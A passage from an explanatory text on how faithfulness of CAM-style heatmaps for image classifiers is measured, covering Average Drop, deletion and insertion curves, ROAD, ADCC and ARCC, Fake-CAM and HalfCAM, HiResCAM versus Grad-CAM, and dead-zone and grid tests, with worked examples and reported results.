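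The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on another. The drops are 25% and 0%, so Average Drop is 12.5% and Increase is 50%. A good heatmap should have a low Average Drop and a high Increase. (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, print a formula that divides by the masked image's confidence instead. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would then count as 300%, not 75%.)

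On ImageNet, Chattopadhay and colleagues measured an Average Drop of 46.56% for Grad-CAM and 36.84% for Grad-CAM++. Later figures for Grad-CAM vary widely. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) reports 66.42% for VGG-16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 19.1% for VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on 2,000 of those images. With that average, VGG-16's drop could be at most 57.4%, even if the other two networks lost no confidence. The sample of images is unlikely to explain such a gap. The two papers probably differ in some detail, such as the layer, the scaling or the network's weights, so an Average Drop from one paper can't serve as a benchmark for another.

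Khadka and colleagues also ran the reverse test, hiding the highlighted region and measuring the loss. The two tests together are more informative than either alone:

| Networks explained with Grad-CAM | Loss when only the highlighted part remains | Loss when the highlighted part is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
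| Two vision transformers | 0.79 | 0.11 |

The convolutional networks kept most of their confidence when shown only the highlighted part of the image, and hiding that part lowered their confidence more than hiding the rest. On the transformers the pattern reversed, which suggests that Grad-CAM mostly highlighted parts of the image that those networks did not rely on.

Increase in Confidence is a cruder measure because it counts a rise of 0.0001 as much as a rise of 0.5. According to Poppi and colleagues, XGrad-CAM, a variant with different weights, is equivalent to Grad-CAM on ResNets. The same reasoning applies to any network that computes class scores directly from averaged feature maps. The three networks in the table's first row all have this design, and Khadka and colleagues found almost the same Average Drop for both methods on them (15.3% and 15.4%). But Increase in Confidence was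 42.0% for Grad-CAM and 37.4% for XGrad-CAM, so a gap of several points on this measure may not reflect a real difference between methods.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Average Drop tests one masked version of each image. Deletion and insertion test a whole series. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both measures, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts. Deletion removes pixels from hottest to coldest and records the classifier's confidence along the way. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first. The score in each case is the area under the confidence curve:

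$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 p\big(x\text{ without its hottest fraction }f\big)\,df\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 p\big(x\text{ with only its hottest fraction }f\big)\,df$$

If the heatmap ranks the pixels well, confidence drops sharply early in deletion and rises early in insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score indicate a good ranking. Software measures confidence at a limited number of steps and joins the points with straight lines.

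Suppose an image has four equal parts, and a classifier's confidence changes as follows when they disappear one by one:

| Parts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coldest first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The deletion score is the area under the top row, which is 0.275. The bottom row is an insertion curve when read from right to left, if both tests hide parts in the same way. The area under that curve is 0.725.

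A metric's name doesn't reliably indicate what a paper computed. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion score" that removes the least salient pixels first, stops at 90% and counts a larger area as better. Other researchers measure the area above the curve, which also makes a higher score better.

The area under the deletion curve also depends on the curve's starting value, which is the classifier's confidence in the full image. A classifier that starts at 60% confidence will usually have a lower deletion score than one that starts at 99%, even if both heatmaps are useless. To compare networks, researchers can divide each curve by its starting value. They can also delete pixels in random order and measure how much better the heatmap's order scores on the same network.

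Redundant evidence causes a harder problem. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail alone. Hiding just one of them doesn't change the prediction, so a test that hides one region would suggest that the classifier uses neither. A deletion curve does better because it continues until both are hidden. But confidence stays high until then, so even a perfect heatmap scores worse than it would for a classifier that uses only the face.

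With insertion, restoring the tail alone makes the network answer "dog" again, even if the face supplied most of the evidence in the original photograph. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly objects that a high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to raise the network's confidence along one particular series of altered images, but not how the network computes its answer. Different computations inside the network may produce the same answer.

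### Why a masked image is a strange image

Blacking out the highlighted region produces an image unlike the whole photographs the classifier was trained on. The classifier's confidence may fall because the hole looks odd or has sharp edges, even if the hole removed no important evidence, and this makes a poor heatmap look good. The shape of the hole can also reveal the class. If the missing pixels trace the outline of a bird, the classifier may recognise the silhouette and its confidence may stay high, which makes a good heatmap look poor.

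*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that for this reason, filling every hole with a fixed value can confound the results. It adds that the score also depends on how many pixels are removed at a time and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. The choice of class matters most for misclassified images. If a classifier calls a cat a dog, removing the pixels that misled it should lower its confidence in "dog" but may raise its confidence in "cat".

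A blurred fill changes an image less abruptly than a black one. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes tests on 500 images that replace 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred copy, on the grounds that the results stay closer to natural images. Hooker and colleagues' more thorough method, ROAR, removes the highlighted pixels and retrains the network on what remains, so the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels. But ROAR needs a training run for every heatmap method and every amount of removal, and it tests a new network, which may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

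Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) proposed ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to avoid the retraining. ROAD uses noisy linear imputation, which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Where the neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all of them together. For example, in a row of pixels with values 0.2, missing, missing and 0.8, the two gaps become 0.4 and 0.6, since each is then the average of the values on either side. The procedure also adds a little random noise, which makes the filled patch harder to recognise by its smoothness.

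The test then removes pixels in two orders. Most relevant first (MoRF) starts with the hottest pixels and should lower confidence quickly. Least relevant first (LeRF) starts with the coldest and should hardly affect it. Domeniconi and colleagues combine the two by averaging the difference over several amounts of removal:

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(p\big(x_{\text{LeRF},k}\big)-p\big(x_{\text{MoRF},k}\big)\Big),\qquad K=\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\}$$

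If confidence is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with the coldest pixels removed and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the hottest removed, the differences are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and ROAD is their mean, 0.6. A random ranking should score about 0, and a backwards ranking scores below 0. The subtraction also cancels some of the harm from the filling itself, because both orders alter the same number of pixels.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods with and without retraining the classifier. With their imputation, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 when they replaced the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they replaced the least relevant first. Retraining therefore barely changed the order of the methods, which is a good reason to skip it, although the agreement does not prove that either ranking is correct.

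Imputation can also restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises apples by their red colour and a heatmap highlights the middle of the apple. ROAD removes those pixels and fills the hole with red from the rim. The classifier's confidence barely changes, so the heatmap gets a poor score even though it is accurate. Any fill that resembles its surroundings has this weakness, but other fills make the image look strange.

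### Fake-CAM and HalfCAM

Poppi and colleagues showed that a meaningless heatmap can easily score well on Average Drop. Their Fake-CAM has a value of 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map removes only that pixel, so the classifier receives almost the whole picture. The table gives their results for VGG-16 in percent, with arrows showing whether lower or higher is better.

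| Measure | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop ↓ | 0.15 | 66.42 | 32.88 | 26.13 |
| Increase ↑ | 45.51 | 5.92 | 20.10 | 24.75 |
| Deletion ↓ | 32.87 | 11.12 | 8.82 | 9.52 |
| Insertion ↑ | 35.70 | 19.56 | 36.60 | 47.00 |
| Coherency ↑ | 100.00 | 69.20 | 89.34 | 93.83 |
| Complexity ↓ | 100.00 | 15.65 | 26.33 | 20.27 |
| ADCC ↑ | 0.01 | 53.52 | 75.65 | 81.66 |

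Fake-CAM's Average Drop is nearly perfect. Its Increase is close to 50% because changing a single pixel raises confidence about as often as it lowers it. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both measures for every network, but in their results Score-CAM had a higher Increase on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%).

Fake-CAM scores far worse than the real methods on deletion, but insertion fails to expose it on VGG-16, where it easily beats Grad-CAM. All but one of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same heat, so the order in which they return depends on how the software breaks ties. This arbitrary order apparently restored VGG-16's confidence sooner than Grad-CAM's ranking did.

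To penalise such maps, Poppi and colleagues combined Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average heat per pixel, so a map of ones scores 1 and a map with a small hot spot scores close to 0. Coherency tests whether the heatmap stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. With $H(x)$ for the heatmap of image $x$ and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, it is a correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

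$$\text{Coherency}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\mathrm{corr}\big(H(x\odot H(x)),\,H(x)\big)\Big)$$

The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus Average Drop, with all three as fractions:

$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

A heatmap with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and a drop of 0.2 scores

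$$3\left(\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.7}+\frac{1}{0.8}\right)^{-1}=\frac{3}{3.79}\approx 0.79$$

Fake-CAM has almost the maximum complexity, and that alone brings its ADCC down to practically zero.

The complexity term raises the ADCC of compact heatmaps whether or not the classifier's evidence is compact. On ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM preserved confidence much better than Grad-CAM, with a drop of 7.20% versus 28.06%. Grad-CAM still had the higher ADCC (76.09% versus 75.38%) because its heatmaps were less complex (25.57% versus 46.86%). If the network used a large part of each image, the less accurate heatmaps received the higher score.

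ADCC also depends on whether results are averaged before or after taking the harmonic mean. Poppi and colleagues' figures match the harmonic mean of the dataset averages. The same calculation would give about 0.41 for Khadka and colleagues' results for Grad-CAM on vision transformers, but they report 0.17. They presumably computed ADCC for each image and then averaged the scores. In that case, an image scores 0 if the classifier loses all its confidence, however coherent and compact the map is.

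Domeniconi and colleagues found a map that fools ADCC as well. HalfCAM is 0.5 everywhere, apart from one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Those two pixels ensure that scaling the map to run from 0 to 1 leaves it unchanged. Multiplying an image by HalfCAM halves its pixel values, which many classifiers tolerate. Complexity is 0.5, and coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image. If confidence falls by 10%, ADCC is

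$$3\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{-1}\approx 0.73$$

That is well above Grad-CAM's 0.54 on VGG-16. A dimmer map with a value of 0.3 everywhere and the same 10% loss of confidence would have an ADCC of about 0.85, higher than Score-CAM's 0.82.

In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods. It scored low on ROAD, as did a map of random values and a map like Fake-CAM. Nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels have the same heat, so removing the hottest or coldest first amounts to removing them in an arbitrary order.

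### ARCC and the dataset of shapes

ROAD also has a limitation, because it uses only the ranking of the pixels, not their values. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns a faint 0.1 into 0.75 and makes most of the image look highlighted. The ranking stayed the same, so the ROAD score remained at 0.71.

They therefore proposed ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of one minus Average Drop:

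$$\text{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Flattening the map lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC also penalises HalfCAM, which would score about 0.06 with a ROAD of 0.02.

The formula needs a rule for negative values. ROAD is below 0 when a heatmap ranks the pixels backwards, and the harmonic mean is not meaningful for negative values. A map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and a ROAD of −0.5 would have an ARCC of 5.6, far above the intended maximum of 1. Software could avoid this by treating negative values as zero, but anyone who reports ARCC should state how their software handles them.

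Domeniconi and colleagues needed images with a known right answer to test which score best identifies a good heatmap. They placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some hollow, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The classifier had to name the type of shape. Colour, size, rotation and position were random, and every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help identify the shape. The test images used backgrounds that did not appear in the training images.

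The researchers trained ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which all reached about 99% accuracy. For each network they made heatmaps with ten methods and compared every map with the exact outline of the shape. Their measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which is 1 if the map is proportional to the mask and 0 if the two don't overlap:

$$\text{sim}(H,M)=\frac{\sum_p H_pM_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p H_p^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p M_p^2}}$$

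They then calculated how well each evaluation score correlated with this similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, where the known answer comes mainly from removing a beak or a wing and measuring the effect on the network. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop again came last.

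The case against Average Drop is strong, since it failed on two datasets with different definitions of a good heatmap and also accepts HalfCAM. The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. Many shapes in the first dataset were small, and cosine similarity, like ARCC's complexity term, depends on how much heat lies outside the shape, so that term gave ARCC an advantage. ARCC had no clear lead on FunnyBirds, where the known answer depends on the effect of removing parts.

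We can also learn little from the comparison about Grad-CAM as people normally use it. The ten methods included Grad-CAM++ and Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM, and the researchers took the CAM maps from the end of each network's shallowest stage instead of its last convolutional layer.

### Is the whole shape the right answer?

Domeniconi and colleagues assume that the known answer is the complete shape. They argue that the decisions must come from the shape because the background carries no information about the class and the networks are 99% accurate. This is reasonable up to a point, since a network could not reach 99% by guessing from the background.

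However, high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses every pixel of the shape. One corner might be enough to distinguish a square from a triangle, a short stretch of curved edge would identify a circle, and a small part of the interior is enough to tell a filled shape from a hollow one. Suppose the network relies on a corner that makes up a tenth of the shape, and a heatmap highlights exactly that corner. The map is perfectly faithful, but its cosine similarity with the whole shape is only $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$. A map that covers the entire shape would score 1, even though 90% of its heat lies on pixels the network doesn't use.

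High accuracy also doesn't rule out all influence from the background. A triangular roof behind a circle could lower the network's confidence in "circle" without changing its prediction. A heatmap that reflected this influence would score lower, even though the influence is real. The known answer is best understood as the region that contains nearly all the useful evidence, rather than as a map of what each network used.

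A direct check would be to alter one part of a shape at a time, for example by rounding off a corner or filling in the middle, and record which changes affect the score. FunnyBirds does something similar with parts of birds, so it is the more convincing of the two tests of reliance, although its parts are too large to test fine detail.

Domeniconi and colleagues also used ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM, their method for sharpening heatmaps, which multiplies the map from a shallow layer by the maps from deeper layers. On ImageNet, this raised ARCC in 13 of 20 combinations of network and CAM method. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 shrinks the middling ones (0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25), so RefineCAM usually makes maps more compact. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ARCC's complexity term. Reporting ROAD separately would show whether the refined maps also ranked the pixels better.

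### An audit of silicon wafers

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which described the nearly identical blobs on silicon wafers, also reports a test in which Grad-CAM did very badly. Each pixel in the wafer images marks a working chip, a faulty chip or the background outside the wafer. The researchers replaced the most strongly highlighted pixels with the background value and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell.

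| Network and heatmap method | Hottest 5% removed | Hottest 10% removed | Hottest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer. Attention Rollout uses the transformer's attention weights to trace how information from each image patch passes through the layers to the output. The pixels it highlighted most strongly mattered far more to the prediction than Grad-CAM's did on the other networks.

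Both the architecture and the saliency method vary in the table, so ViT-Tiny could have scored well because Attention Rollout is the better method or because a transformer bases its decisions on fewer pixels. The researchers ran several controls to separate these explanations. Grad-CAM applied to ViT-Tiny had a deletion score of 0.492, compared with 0.221 for Attention Rollout on the same network and 0.480 for removing pixels at random. Attention Rollout therefore accounted for the transformer's good result.

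They also compared Grad-CAM with random removal on the other networks. ResNet18 scored 0.486 with Grad-CAM and 0.498 with random removal. DenseNet121 scored 0.544 and 0.508, so its Grad-CAM ranking was slightly worse than random. Doing no better than chance is a bad sign for any heatmap, but it can happen with Grad-CAM, which has been proven to sometimes highlight regions that a network does not use.

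A third control was RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and assigns heat to the places that were visible when the network's confidence was high. With RISE, all four networks had deletion scores between 0.09 and 0.13. The convolutional networks therefore depended on identifiable pixels that Grad-CAM had failed to find. RISE had an advantage because it builds its maps by masking the image, which is similar to what the deletion test does. But Grad-CAM also failed to beat random removal, and that result doesn't depend on RISE.

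Accuracy doesn't explain the result either. On the 140 test wafers that all four networks classified correctly, the deletion scores hardly changed, at 0.216 for ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout and 0.45 to 0.55 for the others with Grad-CAM. Accuracy could have mattered because ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four, and a weaker classifier might rely on simpler, more compact evidence.

Changing the fill did change the ranking. When the researchers blurred the hottest pixels instead of blanking them, ResNet18 with Grad-CAM had the best deletion score, 0.559, and ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout fell to third with 0.693. They suggest that blurring leaves traces of a compact defect, which would penalise a map that pinpoints one. On wafers, filling with the background value is a more natural way to remove a chip, though a gap in the middle of a wafer is still unusual. Neither fill is neutral,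 so a claim that one method is more faithful than another should specify the fill used.

Wafers without a defect show another limit of deletion. This class had high deletion scores for every network, from 0.59 to 0.87, and the highest of any class for DenseNet121 and ViT-Tiny. This is probably because the evidence for "no defect" is the absence of a pattern, and removing chips at the hottest points does not create a pattern. Healthy X-rays would present the same problem.

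The researchers repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. This time Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks where it was used. On ResNet18, for example, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.413 and RISE had 0.886. Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score of the four standard pairings, 0.770, yet its maps matched the marked defects best, with a mean IoU of 0.244 against 0.133 for ResNet18. A developer who chose among the four by mask agreement would therefore pick the one that did worst in the deletion test. Each network was trained only once, so the exact order may not be reliable, but the results are enough to show that Grad-CAM's failure on wafers does not extend to every dataset.

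### Coarse heatmaps and single pixels

Grad-CAM may have done poorly on the wafers partly because its cells were too large. Swin-Tiny's final layer has only 2 by 2 cells for a wafer image 64 pixels wide, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. The hottest 20% of the image is 819 pixels, less than one cell. Which pixels were hidden within that cell depended on how the software enlarged the map, not on anything the network had computed about them. Smaller cells would not necessarily have helped, because Grad-CAM did no better than chance on ViT-Tiny, even though its patches are only 4 pixels wide.

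In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) found the same mismatch on ordinary images. They first used faithfulness correlation, which measures whether altering individual pixels changes the prediction more when the map highlights those pixels more strongly. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the correlations for Grad-CAM ranged from −0.018 to 0.058. Those for Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and the researchers' own method were also close to zero.

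Caicedo and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which requires finer detail than Grad-CAM provides. If the final layer has 7 by 7 cells and the image is 224 pixels wide, Grad-CAM has one value for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. It cannot identify which of the 1,024 pixels in a block matter most, and altering a few of them usually has little effect on the prediction anyway.

They replaced it with Region Deletion AUC, which removes whole patches in order of their average heat. The patches are 32 pixels wide for images of that size. At each of ten steps, it records the drop in the class's probability as a share of the original probability. The score is the area under that curve, so higher is better here. Over 24 combinations of network and dataset, with about 200 images each, Grad-CAM averaged 0.606, Grad-CAM++ 0.597, the new method 0.594 and Eigen-CAM 0.572.

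Grad-CAM's lead over the new method was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.011. It is more credible than most such leads because the researchers were reporting that their own method scored lower. Eigen-CAM produced the most concentrated maps in every combination but had the lowest average deletion score, so a compact heatmap is not necessarily faithful. This is also relevant to ADCC and ARCC.

Near-zero correlations for every method could also have meant that all the heatmaps were poor. Larger patches make the test fairer to coarse maps, but the new scores don't rule that out, because the comparison doesn't include removing patches in random order. Removing patches in any order eventually destroys the prediction and produces a positive score. Grad-CAM's 0.606 would be good evidence that its hottest regions matter to the network if a random order averaged 0.4, but if that average were 0.59,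 the heatmaps would be little better than a random order.

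## Can Grad-CAM highlight regions the model did not use?

Yes, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight, its average gradient, for the whole map. If the rest of the network uses the feature map in one place and ignores it in another, Grad-CAM can still highlight both places. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traced this fault to the averaging step and proposed a method without it.

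### One weight for the whole feature map

Suppose a network has a single feature map before its output, and the class score is simply the map's top-left value:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}\qquad y=A_{11}\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 0.25 and marks both corners equally. HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and marks only the top left:

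$$\text{Grad-CAM}=0.25\,A=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad \text{HiResCAM}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}\odot A=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM can even highlight the unused corner more than the corner that determines the class score. If the unused corner's value were 400 instead of 4, the class score would still be 4, but the scaled Grad-CAM map would be 1 in the unused corner and only 0.01 in the other.

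Averaging the gradients can also hide a region the network uses. Suppose the class score is the top-left value minus twice the bottom-right value. The gradients are 1 and −2 in those corners and 0 elsewhere, so their average is −0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average, which makes both corners negative, and the ReLU leaves a blank map. HiResCAM still marks the top left, which added 4 to the score.

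### When HiResCAM is exact

HiResCAM's guarantee holds at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in a single fully connected layer. In such a network, the class score is a weighted sum of all the cells of all the feature maps, plus a constant:

$$y=b+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's value at a position is therefore exactly what the position adds to the class score. Grad-CAM replaces each weight with the average weight of its feature map, $\bar w^k$, which produces this error at position $(i,j)$:

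$$\sum_k\left(\bar w^k-w^k_{ij}\right)A^k_{ij}$$

The error disappears if each feature map has the same weight everywhere, as in networks that average every feature map before the fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet as examples. The two methods also agree if several layers follow the averaging, but then neither map breaks down the score exactly.

| What follows the last feature maps | Do the two methods agree? | Is the map an exact breakdown of the class score? |
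|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then one fully connected layer (ResNet, DenseNet) | Yes | Yes, with both |
| Averaging, then several layers | Yes | No |
| One fully connected layer, without averaging | Usually not | Only with HiResCAM |
| Several fully connected layers, without averaging (VGG-16) | Usually not | No |

Grad-CAM maps can therefore be bad for reasons other than gradient averaging. On the silicon wafers, Grad-CAM ranked pixels no better than chance for ResNet18 and DenseNet121. HiResCAM would have done just as badly if those networks had their standard design and the maps came from the last layer.

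The guarantee applies only to the raw class score, while softmax probabilities depend on the differences between class scores. A cell that adds 5 to the score of every class gets heat but has no effect on the probabilities. The guarantee also applies to cells of the feature maps, not to pixels, and each cell responds to a wide area of the image.

### Why people may prefer the less faithful map

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without averaging, because the two methods give identical maps on the standard versions.

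They first measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions to the class score. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every class, because the true contributions are the HiResCAM map. The distances therefore measure how far Grad-CAM departs from the true contributions, and the evidence for HiResCAM comes from the proof.

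Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM. Its mean IoU was 0.318 on the ResNet and 0.294 on the DenseNet, compared with 0.291 and 0.289 for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM covers more of the object because it also highlights areas the network did not use.

In an online study, 42 workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of image and class, without knowing which method produced each map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused in 80% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 13%.

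Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use IoU to judge whether a heatmap method is correct, since an accurate map of a flawed classifier gets a low score. They accept IoU as a measure of the classifier when the heatmap method is guaranteed to highlight only what the classifier used, because a low score then means the classifier used something outside the object. This is a sensible way to tell a faulty classifier from a faulty heatmap, though it is still approximate because feature-map cells don't correspond exactly to image pixels.

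The fault can also make a sound classifier look bad. In two examples from a chest CT classifier, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the lungs.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom part of its input image, so any heat a heatmap shows there is certainly wrong. They started with a network like VGG-16, whose last feature maps have 14 rows of cells, and permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows to zero. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping areas of the image, so the cells in the remaining rows still respond to some of the pixels below them. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output.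 The researchers call this strip the dead zone.

After training on ImageNet, the network's first guess was right on 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% for the same network with no weights blocked. The researchers think the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the dead zone. For one set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the other, they asked an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on top of another and cropped them so that the lower animal lay mostly in the dead zone.

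Their measure compares the size of the heat in the dead zone with that of the whole map:

$$\mu=100\times\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{dead zone}}H_p^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_p H_p^2}}$$

The score differs from the share of heat in the dead zone. A uniform map would score about 49, even though the zone covers only 24% of the image. The correct score is 0. The table gives the average scores, including Opti-CAM's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added Opti-CAM, another CAM method, in a shorter version of the paper presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025.

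| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM did better than a uniform map, but it still put measurable heat on pixels that could not affect the model's output. EigenCAM did worst, probably because it uses only the feature maps, so blocking the weights after them cannot change its map of a given image. ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use gradients, but like Grad-CAM they give each feature map a single weight, so removing gradients is not enough to fix the problem.

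HiResCAM's perfect score follows from its formula, because the gradient is zero in every blocked cell. But it also misses pixels that this network can use. The blocked cells lie over the bottom 144 pixel rows, and only 54 of those rows are unable to affect the network's output. The other 90 can affect it through the cells above them, yet HiResCAM leaves almost all of that area dark.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much smaller, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one fully connected layer. The fully connected layer ignores the bottom half of the feature maps, and all the other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected heat is positive in every cell whose patch of the image is not completely black. The guaranteed minimum heat rises with the patch's brightness and is the same whether or not the network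 can use the cell.

A positive expected value is a fairly weak result, and the trained network is stronger evidence. Before the ReLU, a cell's value is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU turns negative values into zeros, which makes the average positive, but any given cell gets heat in only about half of such random networks. The theorem also does not directly cover trained networks, as the researchers acknowledge. They point out that a single fully connected layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but ResNets average their feature maps before that layer, so its weights cannot differ between the top and bottom of the image.

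### Two dogs in a grid

The DiFull test creates a similar situation without retraining the network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and processed each one separately. Each had its own classification stage, so only the top-left photograph could affect the top-left score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs always belonged to the same class, such as dogs.

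The score is the share of heat that falls on the correct photograph, so a uniform map scores 0.25. The researchers made 2,000 heatmaps with each method on VGG11 and ResNet18, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM highlighted both dogs. The gradient was zero outside the top-left photograph, but Grad-CAM averaged it into one positive weight for the whole grid. The second dog was highlighted because it activated the same feature maps. If both dogs activated those maps equally and nothing else was highlighted, the score would be 0.5. LayerCAM, which uses each cell's gradient separately, avoided the error.

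Grad-CAM did worse when Rao and colleagues applied it to earlier layers. At the level of the input image, it produced strong heat in all four photographs, mostly along edges and regardless of the class, and its median score was below that of a uniform map. An extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), tested seven networks at every depth and found that Grad-CAM located the right photograph poorly except near the final layer. Maps from earlier layers are sharper, but the extra detail can be misleading.

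DiFull's separate classification stages are artificial, as Rao and colleagues accept. In the ordinary version of these networks, the class score combines evidence from the whole grid, so both dogs would raise the score and heat on both would be correct. Rao and colleagues got similar results with a milder version in which each stage could also respond to pixels just across the border, but that version still has separate stages, so it only partly addresses this problem. DiFull shows what Grad-CAM does when a network treats positions differently, but not how often ordinary networks do so. It also can't show whether the heat within the correct photograph is in the right place.

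### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Grad-CAM has a good reputation partly because it passed a well-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The parameter-randomisation test starts with a heatmap from a trained network. It then replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and makes a new heatmap after each layer until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps. The researchers also tried randomising each layer on its own.

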